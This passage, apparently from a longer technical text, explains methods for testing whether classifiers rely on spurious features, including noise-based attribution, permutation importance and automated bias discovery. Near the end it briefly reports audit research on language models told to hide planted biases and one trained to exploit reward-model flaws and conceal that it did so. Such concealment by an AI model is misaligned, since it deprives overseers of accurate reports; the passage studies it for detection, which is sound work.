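Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. This is a poor standard for detecting spurious reliance. If a network uses the water to identify drakes, a faithful map should highlight the water, but by this standard it would look worse than a misleading map that highlights the duck.

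SmoothGrad needs the model's gradients, whereas LIME needs only its outputs, but the two are closely related. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a variant called C-LIME, which adds normally distributed noise to the features instead of switching them off. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, with equal weight for every noisy copy. They proved that with the same noise, SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree in expectation, which in practice means with enough copies. Both give feature i the score

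cov(f(a), aᵢ) / σ²,

where a is a noisy copy of the input. The covariance measures how far the output and the feature rise and fall together.

For f(x) = x³ at x = 1, both methods give 3(1 + σ²), which is 3.03 with σ = 0.1 and 6 with σ = 1. The two methods agree with each other at any noise level, but they are close to the gradient itself, which is 3, only when the noise is small. A larger σ describes the model's behaviour over a wider neighbourhood. It also makes the explanation steadier, since Agarwal and colleagues show that the limit on how fast the scores can change between inputs is inversely proportional to σ.

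Averaging gradients and fitting a linear model agree only if the model's output has no jumps. If the bird model's output is just +1 or −1, its gradient is zero everywhere except at the boundary between the labels, so averaging gradients gives zero. A linear model fitted to the same outputs would still show that both features matter.

### Scores in bits

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, use noise to ask how little of a picture a network needs. Their method inserts an information bottleneck, a layer that restricts how much information passes through, into a trained network. If R is a value inside the network, the bottleneck passes on

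Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is noise with the same mean and variance as R usually has. With λ = 1 the value passes unchanged, and with λ = 0 only noise passes. For each picture, the method searches for the values of λ that minimise

classification error + β × information passed,

where the constant β sets the price of information. The result is a map of how many bits each region contributes. If R is one standard deviation above its mean, for example, an equal mixture of signal and noise (λ = 0.5) counts as 0.64 bits, and λ = 0.9 counts as 3.2 bits. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces scored up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree scored almost none.

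Most attribution scores have no natural unit, so it's unclear what a low score means. Here, a score of zero guarantees that the network can make its prediction without that region, because the calculation can overestimate the information that passes but never underestimate it.

But the guarantee is only that the network doesn't need a zero-scoring region. Schulz and colleagues point out that the network may still use information from that region when there is no noise. If the bird alone is enough to classify a landbird on land, the method can replace the land with noise with little effect on the classification. The land will then score close to zero even if the network normally relies on it, so a zero for a suspected background doesn't show that the model ignores it. A high score is more informative because it suggests that the network could not easily do without that region, though the size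 of the score depends on β. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applies the same method to text models, with a score for each token (a word or part of one).

### Imprecise masks and unfamiliar inputs

Tests that add noise to one region depend on how accurately the masks mark that region. The masks in Salient ImageNet often cover only part of the feature. This is less serious with noise than with blacking out, because a core region that gets noise by mistake is still partly visible. Singla and colleagues also enlarged each core mask by up to 30 pixels in every direction, in pictures 224 pixels wide. The enlarged masks cover more of the object but also some of its surroundings. If a network relies on the ripples right next to a duck, noise on the enlarged "core" region obscures the ripples too, and the network seems to rely on the duck.

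Singla and Feizi note that their method may miss spurious signals such as gender or race, which a heatmap can't locate because they don't correspond to a region of the image.

Noise can produce off-distribution inputs too. Singla and Feizi point out that camera sensors produce such noise, but few photographs contain heavy static in one region and none in the rest. Adding noise to a black pixel makes it darker than black half of the time. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to values outside the valid range. Moayeri and colleagues cut such values off at 0 and 1, which keeps them valid but weakens the noise in very dark and very bright regions.

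The wrong answers can help show whether a network is responding to the noise itself. If noise on the water makes the network mistake drakes for other birds, the network has probably lost a clue it was using. If most of the wrong answers are one unrelated class with a grainy texture, the network is more likely responding to the noise, like the audio classifiers that labelled pure noise "Static".

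## Why the three questions can rank features differently

Noise of equal strength costs the bird model the same 5.0 points whether it falls on the bird or on the background. Setting the features to zero or permuting them doesn't produce a tie. The table shows how far accuracy falls from the model's usual 93.0%:

| Change to the feature | Points lost, background | Points lost, bird | Larger drop |
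|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 8.8 | 3.0 | Background |
| Draw given the other feature | 14.6 | 8.6 | Background |
| Permute | 19.1 | 23.9 | Bird |
| Add noise (standard deviation 1) | 5.0 | 5.0 | Tie |

The model and the data are the same in every row, so the ranking depends on what takes the feature's place.

Setting a feature to zero removes it, so the model has to predict from the other one. The background alone gives the right answer 90.0% of the time and the bird alone 84.1%, so removing the background leaves the model with the less reliable feature.

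Permuting a feature gives the model false values, and the harm depends on how far they move the sum c + s. Using another picture's background leaves s unchanged half of the time and moves it by 2 otherwise, a root-mean-square change of 1.41. Using another picture's bird gives a root-mean-square change of 2 in c, because c varies more than s. A false bird therefore does more damage than a false background, even though the model still has the true background, which is the better guide of the two.

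Noise changes either feature by the same typical amount. When the noise is very small, its effect measures the gradient, or local slope, of the model's score, which is 1 for both features, so they tie. They also tie under stronger noise, because the model adds the features together. This ranking doesn't depend on how much each feature varies in the data or how well it predicts the label.

### One formula for all the rows

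Every row of the table is a case of one formula, which appears in Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, and in Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*. Let xⱼ be the feature in question, x₋ⱼ the other features and x̃ⱼ the replacement. Then

score of feature j = E[loss(y, f(x̃ⱼ, x₋ⱼ))] − E[loss(y, f(xⱼ, x₋ⱼ))].

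This is the expected loss after the replacement minus the expected loss before it. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the score is the drop in accuracy. The rows differ only in the perturbation rule that produces x̃ⱼ:

- **Zero:** x̃ⱼ = 0.
- **Conditional draw:** x̃ⱼ comes from P(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ), without regard to the label.
- **Permutation:** x̃ⱼ comes from P(xⱼ), independently of the other features and the label.
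- **Noise:** x̃ⱼ = xⱼ + σε, where ε is a draw from the standard normal distribution.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that each rule defines a different quantity, so we should expect different rankings. They also prove that three of the rules (a constant, a permutation and a conditional draw) give a score of zero to the same features, namely those that add no information about the label once the others are known. The proof applies to the best possible model under a strictly convex loss (one whose curve bends upwards everywhere, as squared error does) and assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others. A trained model may be well short of the best possible one, and the rules can then also disagree about which features score zero.

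For squared error and the best possible model, Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that replacing a feature with a conditional draw increases the error exactly twice as much as retraining without it, so the two methods must rank features identically. The factor of two doesn't hold for the bird model, which is not the best possible model and is scored on accuracy. Both methods still rank the background first, though. Retraining without the background lowers accuracy by 8.8 points, compared with 3.0 for the bird.

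A badly chosen rule can miss a feature completely. If a model computes x(1 − x), replacing x with 1 − x never changes the output, even though the output depends only on x.

Conflicting rankings are common. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest on 731 days of bicycle rentals, then scored its 12 features by permutation and by retraining without each one. Both methods ranked temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data in the top six, but in different orders. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between methods that people often treat as interchangeable was below 0.5.

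They recommend several checks before treating such a conflict as a finding. The two methods should explain the same output, divide the input into the same features, and use the same removal method and replacement values. Sampling error should also be too small to explain the difference. The rows of the bird table use different replacement values, so their different rankings aren't evidence that any of the tests is faulty. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which concerns flood detection from satellite radar images, treats such variation as useful because different replacement values can help answer different scientific questions.

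### Permuting a feature is a shift in the data

Permuting the backgrounds and moving the bird model to a reserve where birds and backgrounds are unrelated both gave an accuracy of 73.9%. This is no coincidence. *Do not explain without context* (2021) describes permutation importance as the change in performance between two distributions of data. For the background, these are

before: P(s, c, y)

after: P(s) × P(c, y).

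Permuting the backgrounds keeps the same set of backgrounds and the same pairs of birds and labels, but makes the backgrounds independent of both. The permuted data therefore follow P(c, y) × P(s). The data at the reserve follow P(c | y) × P(s) × P(y), which is the same distribution because P(c | y) × P(y) = P(c, y).

The match is exact because, in this model, the background affects the view of the bird only through the label. In real photographs, the background can also affect the view directly. A duck on a lake has a reflection and may be half under water, so permuting the backgrounds would put half-submerged ducks on meadows, whereas photographs of ducks actually standing on meadows would show their feet. Both tests break the link between background and label, but only the permutation also breaks the link between the background and how the bird looks.

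In tables, such mismatches can produce impossible rows. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) call importance scores based on unrestricted permutations flawed for this reason, and propose scores based on restricted permutations. Their objection applies only weakly to the bird model, because its training data includes landbirds on water, though rarely.

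Permuting the bird also shifts the data, but no reserve could produce the result, because half of the pictures labelled "waterbird" would show a landbird. The 23.9-point drop therefore measures how much the model uses the bird, but doesn't predict how the model would perform at any reserve.

A shift can also make the background systematically misleading, which a permutation can't do because it only makes the background uninformative. If the background agrees with the bird in only one picture in ten, the model's accuracy is 54.8%.

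### Unlimited noise is not removal

One might expect very strong noise to have the same effect as removing a feature, since it destroys all the information in it. For the bird model, it does far more harm:

| Noise added to the background (standard deviation) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93.0% |
| 1 | 87.9% |
| 3 | 71.3% |
| 10 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 50.7% |

Setting the background to zero leaves accuracy at 84.1%, because the model's answer then depends only on the bird. If noise is added to the background instead, accuracy falls towards 50%, or chance, as the noise grows without limit and outweighs the bird.

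Accuracy passes through 84.1% as it falls, at a noise standard deviation of about 1.4. But noise on the bird matches the effect of setting the bird to zero at a standard deviation of about 0.8, so no single noise level has the same effect as removal for both features.

The limit also depends on the model. If the model first clipped the background value to the range −1 to +1, unlimited noise would turn each background into water or land at random, and accuracy would settle at 73.9%, the same as after permuting.

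### Splitting a response into evidence, contradiction and fragility

Two models can react equally strongly to a change for different reasons. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026), published in August 2026, proposes a way to separate such reactions. The name stands for "decomposition of evidence, contradiction and fragility". The method needs two pictures that differ in one respect, such as the same bird on water and on land. Both start out as the same blurred picture and gradually become clear. At each stage t, the method records

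r(t) = model's score for the first picture − its score for the second.

Let d be the difference once both pictures are fully clear, and ε a small threshold. The size of each response, |r(t)|, then counts as

- **evidence** if |d| ≥ ε and r(t) has the same sign as d;
- **contradiction** if |d| ≥ ε and r(t) has the opposite sign;
- **fragility** if |d| < ε.

The three parts, averaged over the stages, add up exactly to the average size of the response. Suppose the differences at three equally weighted stages are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3. The last difference is d, so evidence is (0.1 + 0.3)/3 = 0.13 and contradiction is 0.2/3 = 0.07. If the last difference were 0.01 and ε were 0.02, the whole response would count as fragility.

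Lei You compared evidence with the effect of a shift by training networks to recognise the shape of an object in computer-drawn rooms where the wall colour usually matched the label. Across 52 saved stages of training, the evidence for wall colour minus the evidence for shape had a correlation of 0.936 with the accuracy lost when the link between wall colour and label was reversed. The two tests, though quite different, largely agreed on which networks relied on wall colour.

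The main experiment used 72 networks and the composite pictures of ImageNet-9, in which the object stays the same and the background changes. Three checks, defined without DECAF, recorded how a network behaved:

- A new background changed its answer or lowered the probability of the right class by at least 0.20.
- A new background made it switch to the background's class.
- The new background had almost no effect (less than 0.02), but another disturbance, such as blur or pixelation, did.

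The three parts of the total response correspond to evidence, contradiction and fragility. The comparison used 32 of the networks and matched 8,289 pairs of cases whose total responses differed by at most 5%. In 96.4% of cases, the largest part corresponded to a behaviour that was actually present, compared with 35.0% when using only the total response.

This gap is less impressive than it looks. A single total provides no basis for choosing among three labels, so 35.0% is roughly chance. The checks also overlap with the definitions, since the fragility check requires |d| < 0.02, the same rule DECAF uses to classify a response as fragility. The final difference alone was better than evidence at finding pictures in which a new background disrupts the answer. It ranked a disrupted picture above an undisrupted one 96.0% of the time, compared with 93.0% for evidence.

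Another result, which doesn't depend on these checks, comes from Lei You, who used the same pictures and networks but revealed the pictures patch by patch instead of gradually removing the blur. The total response rose by nearly 80%. Evidence hardly changed, while contradiction grew about 1.8 times and fragility more than fourfold. When the networks were ranked by total response, the two ways of revealing the pictures gave almost unrelated rankings, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.26 for two kinds of background change. When they were ranked by evidence, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.77. Much of the disagreement between perturbation tests may therefore come from how models react to partly revealed pictures, and evidence is a better basis for comparing models than total response.

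A network may be fragile when part of an image is hidden, either because such images are unlike its training data or because it was already close to changing its answer. DECAF doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

### Removing a cue inside the network

A perturbation can also take place partway through the model's calculation. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, did this to find out how long the effect of a visual cue stays tied to the cue's location. Their method has four steps:

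1. Run the network on a picture x, and again on a copy x′ without the cue, for example with a different background.
2. Choose a layer l, and find the internal values that correspond to the cue's location.
3. In the run on x, overwrite those values with the ones from the run on x′.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation.

Let z be the network's raw score for the class it originally predicted, and zₗ that score after the swap at layer l. The withdrawability at that layer is

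Wₗ = (z(x) − zₗ) / (z(x) − z(x′)).

Suppose the score is 8 for the original picture and 5 for the copy without the cue. If a swap at an early layer lowers the score to 5.3, W is (8 − 5.3)/(8 − 5) = 0.9, so the swap has undone most of the cue's effect. If a swap at a late layer lowers it to 7.7, W is 0.1. Wang and Lu call it "lock-in" when W stays at or below 0.20 for three layers in a row.

They tested two networks on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which both the background and a second object are spurious. They used only cues whose removal lowered the score by at least 0.5:

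| Dataset | Network | Cases with lock-in | Median depth at which it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 61% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 57% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 66% |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 62% |

In the paper's subtitle, "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", "removed" means that the cue's original location has been overwritten at a late layer. The cue is still in the input image, and earlier layers have already carried information about the background to other locations, including those of the bird, so the cue's effect persists. If the cue is missing from the input, the score is z(x′) by definition, and none of the effect remains.

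The method itself causes some loss of withdrawability in the transformer. A ViT-B/16 normally takes its answer from a separate class token, which collects information from the whole picture and which Wang and Lu never overwrite. Swapping the picture's patches after the last layer therefore can't change the answer. The ResNet results are more informative because that network averages over all locations at the end, so even a late swap could have had a large effect.

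Lock-in also predicted when a correction would work. Wang and Lu trained a small module to rebuild the missing cue-free values. The module's best result before lock-in was 6.1–8.6 points higher in worst-group accuracy than its best result after lock-in. Someone searching for reliance inside a network could therefore test a late layer at the location of the water and find a low score for the background, even though replacing the water in the picture would change the answer.

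### The claim each question can support

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) recommend deciding what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant before choosing a method. A feature may be irrelevant to a trained model's output, to the accuracy that a newly trained model could reach, or to what happens in the world. They argue against substituting one method for another, or comparing their scores, without knowing that both address the same kind of irrelevance.

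For the tests used on the bird model, a large drop in accuracy supports these claims:

| Test | Claim that a large drop supports |
|---|---|
| Set to zero | The trained model would do much worse if the feature's value were missing, provided that it treats zero as neutral. |
| Retrain without the feature | A new model of the same kind could not make up for the missing feature. |
| Permute | The trained model uses the feature, and false values mislead it. |
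| Shift the data | The trained model would do much worse where the feature and the label are related in this new way. |
| Add noise | The trained model would do much worse if someone measured the feature this much less precisely. |

How much a feature matters under retraining depends on the kind of model being retrained. Raskutti and colleagues give an example in which x₂ = x₁² and the label is also x₁². The feature x₂ adds no information, because x₁ determines it. But a linear model can't square x₁, so it does worse without x₂, while a more flexible model would do just as well.

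If adding small noise around a few pictures causes a drop, that can show that the model relies on a feature. The absence of a drop can't rule out reliance, because the gradient can be zero at one input and not at another.

None of the tests on a trained model shows by itself that a feature is related to the label. Ewald and colleagues prove this for permutation with an example in which two identical columns, x₁ and x₂, are unrelated to the label y. The model outputs x₁ − x₂, which is always zero on real data, and zero is also the best possible prediction. Permuting x₁ raises the average squared error from 1 to 3, so x₁ gets a high score. The score correctly shows that the model uses x₁, even though x₁ is unrelated to y.

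## Finding spurious features that nobody suspected

In most of the tests described so far, the testers already suspected a particular feature, such as the background, and knew which region to cover, which groups to compare or which words to rewrite. Confirming such a suspicion is much easier than discovering a spurious feature that nobody has thought of. An engineer who receives a trained X-ray classifier may not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

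It is hard to tell how well a method discovers such features in ordinary models, because nobody has a full list of what those models rely on. Researchers therefore plant a feature themselves:

1. Add an artefact, such as a tag, to the training pictures of one class.
2. Train a model on these pictures and verify that it relies on the artefact.
3. Show explanations of the model to people who don't know about the artefact, and see whether they notice the problem.

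### A tag, stripes and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this for three tasks: judging bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. Their artefacts were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They trained a small network and a ResNet-50.

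To verify reliance, they took pictures without the artefact that the model had not assigned to the artefact's class. They then added the artefact and measured

spurious score = share of these pictures that the model now assigns to the artefact's class.

The experiments counted a network as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and artefact. They therefore compare very strong reliance with almost none, which should make the problem easier to detect. The bird model falls between these limits, since it changes 51% of its "landbird" labels to "waterbird" when water replaces the land in the pictures.

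Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Feature attribution** colours each pixel by its importance. They used the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and two other gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop.
- **Concept activation** measures how strongly a class's score responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. They used a method called TCAV.
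- **Training-point ranking** lists the training pictures that most affect the model's error on a given picture.

Three measures compare the explanations:

- **Known signal:** how closely the spurious model's explanation of a picture with the artefact matches an ideal one that highlights only the artefact.
- **Cause for concern:** how similar the explanations of the spurious and normal models are for pictures without the artefact. A high value means that nothing would alert the user.
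- **False alarm:** how similar the two models' explanations are for pictures with the artefact. A high value means that a user might wrongly suspect the normal model.

For attribution maps, the similarity is close to 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2–0.4 as weak and anything above 0.75 as high. Two of the four methods gave these results for bone age:

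| Measure | SmoothGrad, tag | Guided Backprop, tag | SmoothGrad, blur | Guided Backprop, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the picture contained one, but they barely highlighted the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag for networks that didn't use it. With the plain gradient on pictures of dogs, the normal network's maps were closer to the ideal tag-only map (0.76) than the spurious network's were (0.71).

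Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of pictures without the tag would not alert anyone to the problem. The figures for Guided Backprop support this. SmoothGrad's similarity of 0.39 is weak, so its maps differed between the two networks. But the difference helps only if a user can trace it to the tag, and two normal networks might also produce different maps.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested them as concepts, but not the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal models. Training-point ranking returned more tagged pictures for the spurious model, but only if the user chose a tagged picture to examine.

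### What people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other uninformed. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
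|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation led the uninformed participants to clearly reject the spurious model. Among those who knew what to look for, only the TCAV group rejected it. SmoothGrad and TCAV did make the uninformed participants more doubtful. With either method, their median rating fell from 4 for the normal model to 3, the middle of the scale, for the spurious one. Without an explanation, it was 4 for both models.

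### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that these measures are hard to interpret. In a test with simple shapes, an ideal map scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure, but a map of random noise scored 0.965. The measures also use different units for different kinds of explanation, so one can't use them to compare a map with a ranking of training pictures.

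Their alternative replaces the human user with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 spurious networks and 100 clean ones. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from, then tested it on explanations from the other 60 networks. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% is no better than chance.

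The pictures came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of computer-drawn shapes, and the artefacts were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture:

| Pictures and artefact | Attribution maps | Influential training pictures | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
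| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on maps of artefact-free pictures from other classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would reveal the problem to a person.

The paper's result is compatible with that of Adebayo and colleagues, because an explanation can contain traces of a spurious feature that people don't notice. The two seem to contradict each other because some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations, according to the paper's subtitle.

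The classifier also had an advantage over an engineer with a single suspicious network, because it had learned from 70 networks with the same artefact, each labelled as spurious. Someone therefore already had to know about the artefact to train it. Training the classifier on squares and testing it on stripes would come closer to discovering an unknown artefact. Still, the study suggests that, at least for simple drawings, people fail for some reason other than a lack of information in the explanations.

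### Credit for a feature that the model never learned

Unknown spurious features are also harder to find if explanations credit harmless ones. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* that LIME and SHAP can produce after-the-fact justifications of a model's output instead of tracing how the input led to it, which they call explanatory inversion.

Their test adds a spurious feature only after training. For example, they trained a network to distinguish circles from squares, then put a bright pixel in the corner of every test picture of a square. The pixel goes with the label, but the network had no opportunity to learn this, so a good explanation should give the pixel no credit. They measured

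inversion score = √[(R² + (1 − F)²) / 2],

where R is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output when that feature is perturbed, and F measures how well the attributions match the effects of removing features. A score of 0 is ideal. Adding the pixel raised SHAP's score from 0.46 to 0.63 and LIME's from 0.54 to 0.62. In a text experiment, adding the word "peach" to most sentences of one class raised SHAP's score from 0.61 to 0.71 but hardly changed LIME's.

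The inversion score has a serious flaw, because a correct explanation can have a high R. In the bird model, setting the background to zero lowers the output c + s by exactly s, so s is the correct attribution. If s changes a little, the attribution and the output change by the same amount, so R is 1 and the inversion score can't be lower than 0.71.

Some of the pixel's credit may also be justified. If the pixel never affected the network's output, occlusion and exact Shapley values with marginal removal would both give it a score of exactly zero. A nonzero score from either method would mean that the network's output depended on the unfamiliar bright spot.

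Tan and colleagues have better evidence from a table in which only two of six columns affected the outcome. They scored how closely SHAP's attributions for a neural network matched the columns' true importance, with 1 being a perfect match. When one of the irrelevant columns became correlated with the outcome, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.83.

Their remedy, Reproduce-by-Poking, adds forward perturbation checks. It changes a feature slightly, without changing the model's prediction, and computes the attribution again. If a is the original attribution, δ its average change over several such checks and λ a constant, the corrected attribution is

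a / (1 + λδ).

Suppose a feature's attribution is 0.6, and three checks give 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7. The average absolute change is 0.2, so with λ = 1 the corrected attribution is 0.5. The correction is based on the assumption that an attribution is unreliable if it fluctuates while the prediction stays the same.

The correction raised SHAP's match with the truth from 0.83 to 0.90 in the table experiment. For pictures with the bright pixel, it lowered SHAP's inversion score from 0.63 to 0.27, but lowered LIME's only from 0.62 to 0.57. On average, the correction reduced the harm from adding a spurious feature by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, but the harm increased in 4 of 15 combinations of model and method.

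### Why the search is hard

A picture cut into 196 patches allows 196 tests of single patches, 19,110 tests of pairs and over 1.2 million tests of triples. There are about 10⁵⁹ possible combinations. Testing only single patches can miss duplicate features, but running many tests produces false alarms. If someone tests 1,000 harmless features and accepts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about 50 of them will look important.

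Some spurious features aren't confined to one part of an image, so covering one region won't remove them. Examples include a patient's sex, a picture's overall tint and the strength of the scanner's magnetic field, which correlates with the label in the breast scans that *SpurBreast* (2025) provides. Blur is another example, and *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective* shows that explanation maps reveal it poorly.

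Even a feature with a clear location may not match the regions that a method tests. Adebayo and colleagues tried automatically cutting pictures into segments and using each segment as a candidate concept. The tag came out as a separate segment in only 25% of the pictures, and the method was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Other features are relations or counts. The word overlap that misled BERT on HANS is a relation between two sentences, so no single word contains it. The length of an answer is a count, and it becomes a column in the data only if someone thinks to measure it.

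*Let Samples Speak* (2025) points out that a search for an unknown bias must start from some assumption about it. One common assumption is that an ordinarily trained model has learned the bias, so its mistakes will tend to be examples that contradict the bias. This works well for the bird model, because the background and bird are mismatched in 10% of pictures but in 71% of the model's mistakes. Someone looking through the mistakes would probably notice the mismatch. The approach works less well if most mistakes have other causes, or if the model makes no mistakes on the available data.

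### Proposing candidates automatically

In recent methods, a program proposes many candidate features, and perturbation tests then rule out those the model doesn't use. In Salient ImageNet, by contrast, people had to judge each highlighted region.

*UNMASK* gives a language model training examples without their labels and asks it to find surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for a text. It keeps patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. After the screening described earlier, a language model edits texts to remove each pattern while keeping their meaning, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

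For natural language inference, this produced ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One of the patterns most strongly associated with a label was "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Neither model relied on it, so a search of the data alone would have wrongly suggested that both did.

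*UNMASK* represents patterns as programs, so it can find patterns in length and relations that a list of suspicious words would miss. But it can't find features that its programs can't express, such as a writer's style. The edits also remove patterns that occur together, so the measured effect may be larger than the effect of any one of them.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for biases that language models don't mention in their written reasoning. They asked seven models to decide on job applications, loans and university admissions. Another language model read 30 inputs for each task and proposed concepts that might affect the decisions. For each concept, they generated two versions of an application, one with the concept and one without, and counted how often the decision changed in each direction.

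To limit false alarms, they divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of concepts, so with 100 concepts each result needed a p-value below 0.05%. They also discarded concepts that the model cited in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed. Among the biases that remained, QwQ-32B accepted 4.0 percentage points more job applicants when their CVs showed that they spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages. Two Gemma 3 models approved 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more loans when the applications were formally worded.

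They then planted biases by instructing a model to favour or disfavour a concept. The method detected 85% of the biases that the model was told to hide, and missed the rest because it misclassified them as mentioned by the model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exercise in which four teams of people investigated a language model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal that it did so.

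The main weakness is that the method never tests a bias that the language model doesn't propose. The edits are another source of error. A quality check removed 42% of the candidate concepts, because many of the edits also changed something else.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that proposes a visual feature a model may rely on, generates or edits pictures to test it, and revises the proposal if the results don't fit. The agent found that CLIP uses classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, uses crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

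Li and colleagues also tested the agent on 130 models deliberately built to rely on particular features, such as a bird detector that responds less strongly to birds away from beaches. The agent did worse when the reliance was unusual, as with a glasses detector that responds more strongly to younger wearers. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent's language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, favoured familiar explanations. Newer language models may do better.

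Ten other models each relied on two features. When a model needed both features, as with a wooden bench on a beach, the agent found both in four of five cases. When either feature was enough, it found both in only one of five. Li and colleagues think the agent stopped searching once it had found one.

Other methods look for candidates in the dataset or inside the model. *ConceptScope* (2025) finds visual concepts linked to a class in the training pictures, which shows what a model could learn but not whether it did. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits a network's internal activity into concepts and examines how each would change if training corrected the network's mistakes. It flags as suspected spurious features the concepts that would rise when missed cases are corrected and fall when false alarms are corrected, then suppresses them to see what happens. These concepts need not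 correspond to one region of the picture.

*S²COPE* (2026) tested its proposals on photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured stickers often appear next to harmless lesions. Its generator produced concepts such as "orange circular marker" without being told about the stickers. To check whether the model relied on them, the researchers inserted a sticker into pictures of malignant lesions that it had classified correctly, and it then got 74.9% of them wrong. After they filtered out training pictures with stickers and retrained the final classifier, the error rate was still 59.9%. The correction was not automatic, because they had used labels for the stickers to decide which concepts to filter.

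The same approach can find flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose and refine possible biases. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, often wrongly favours answers with redundant spaces, which few people would have thought to test for.
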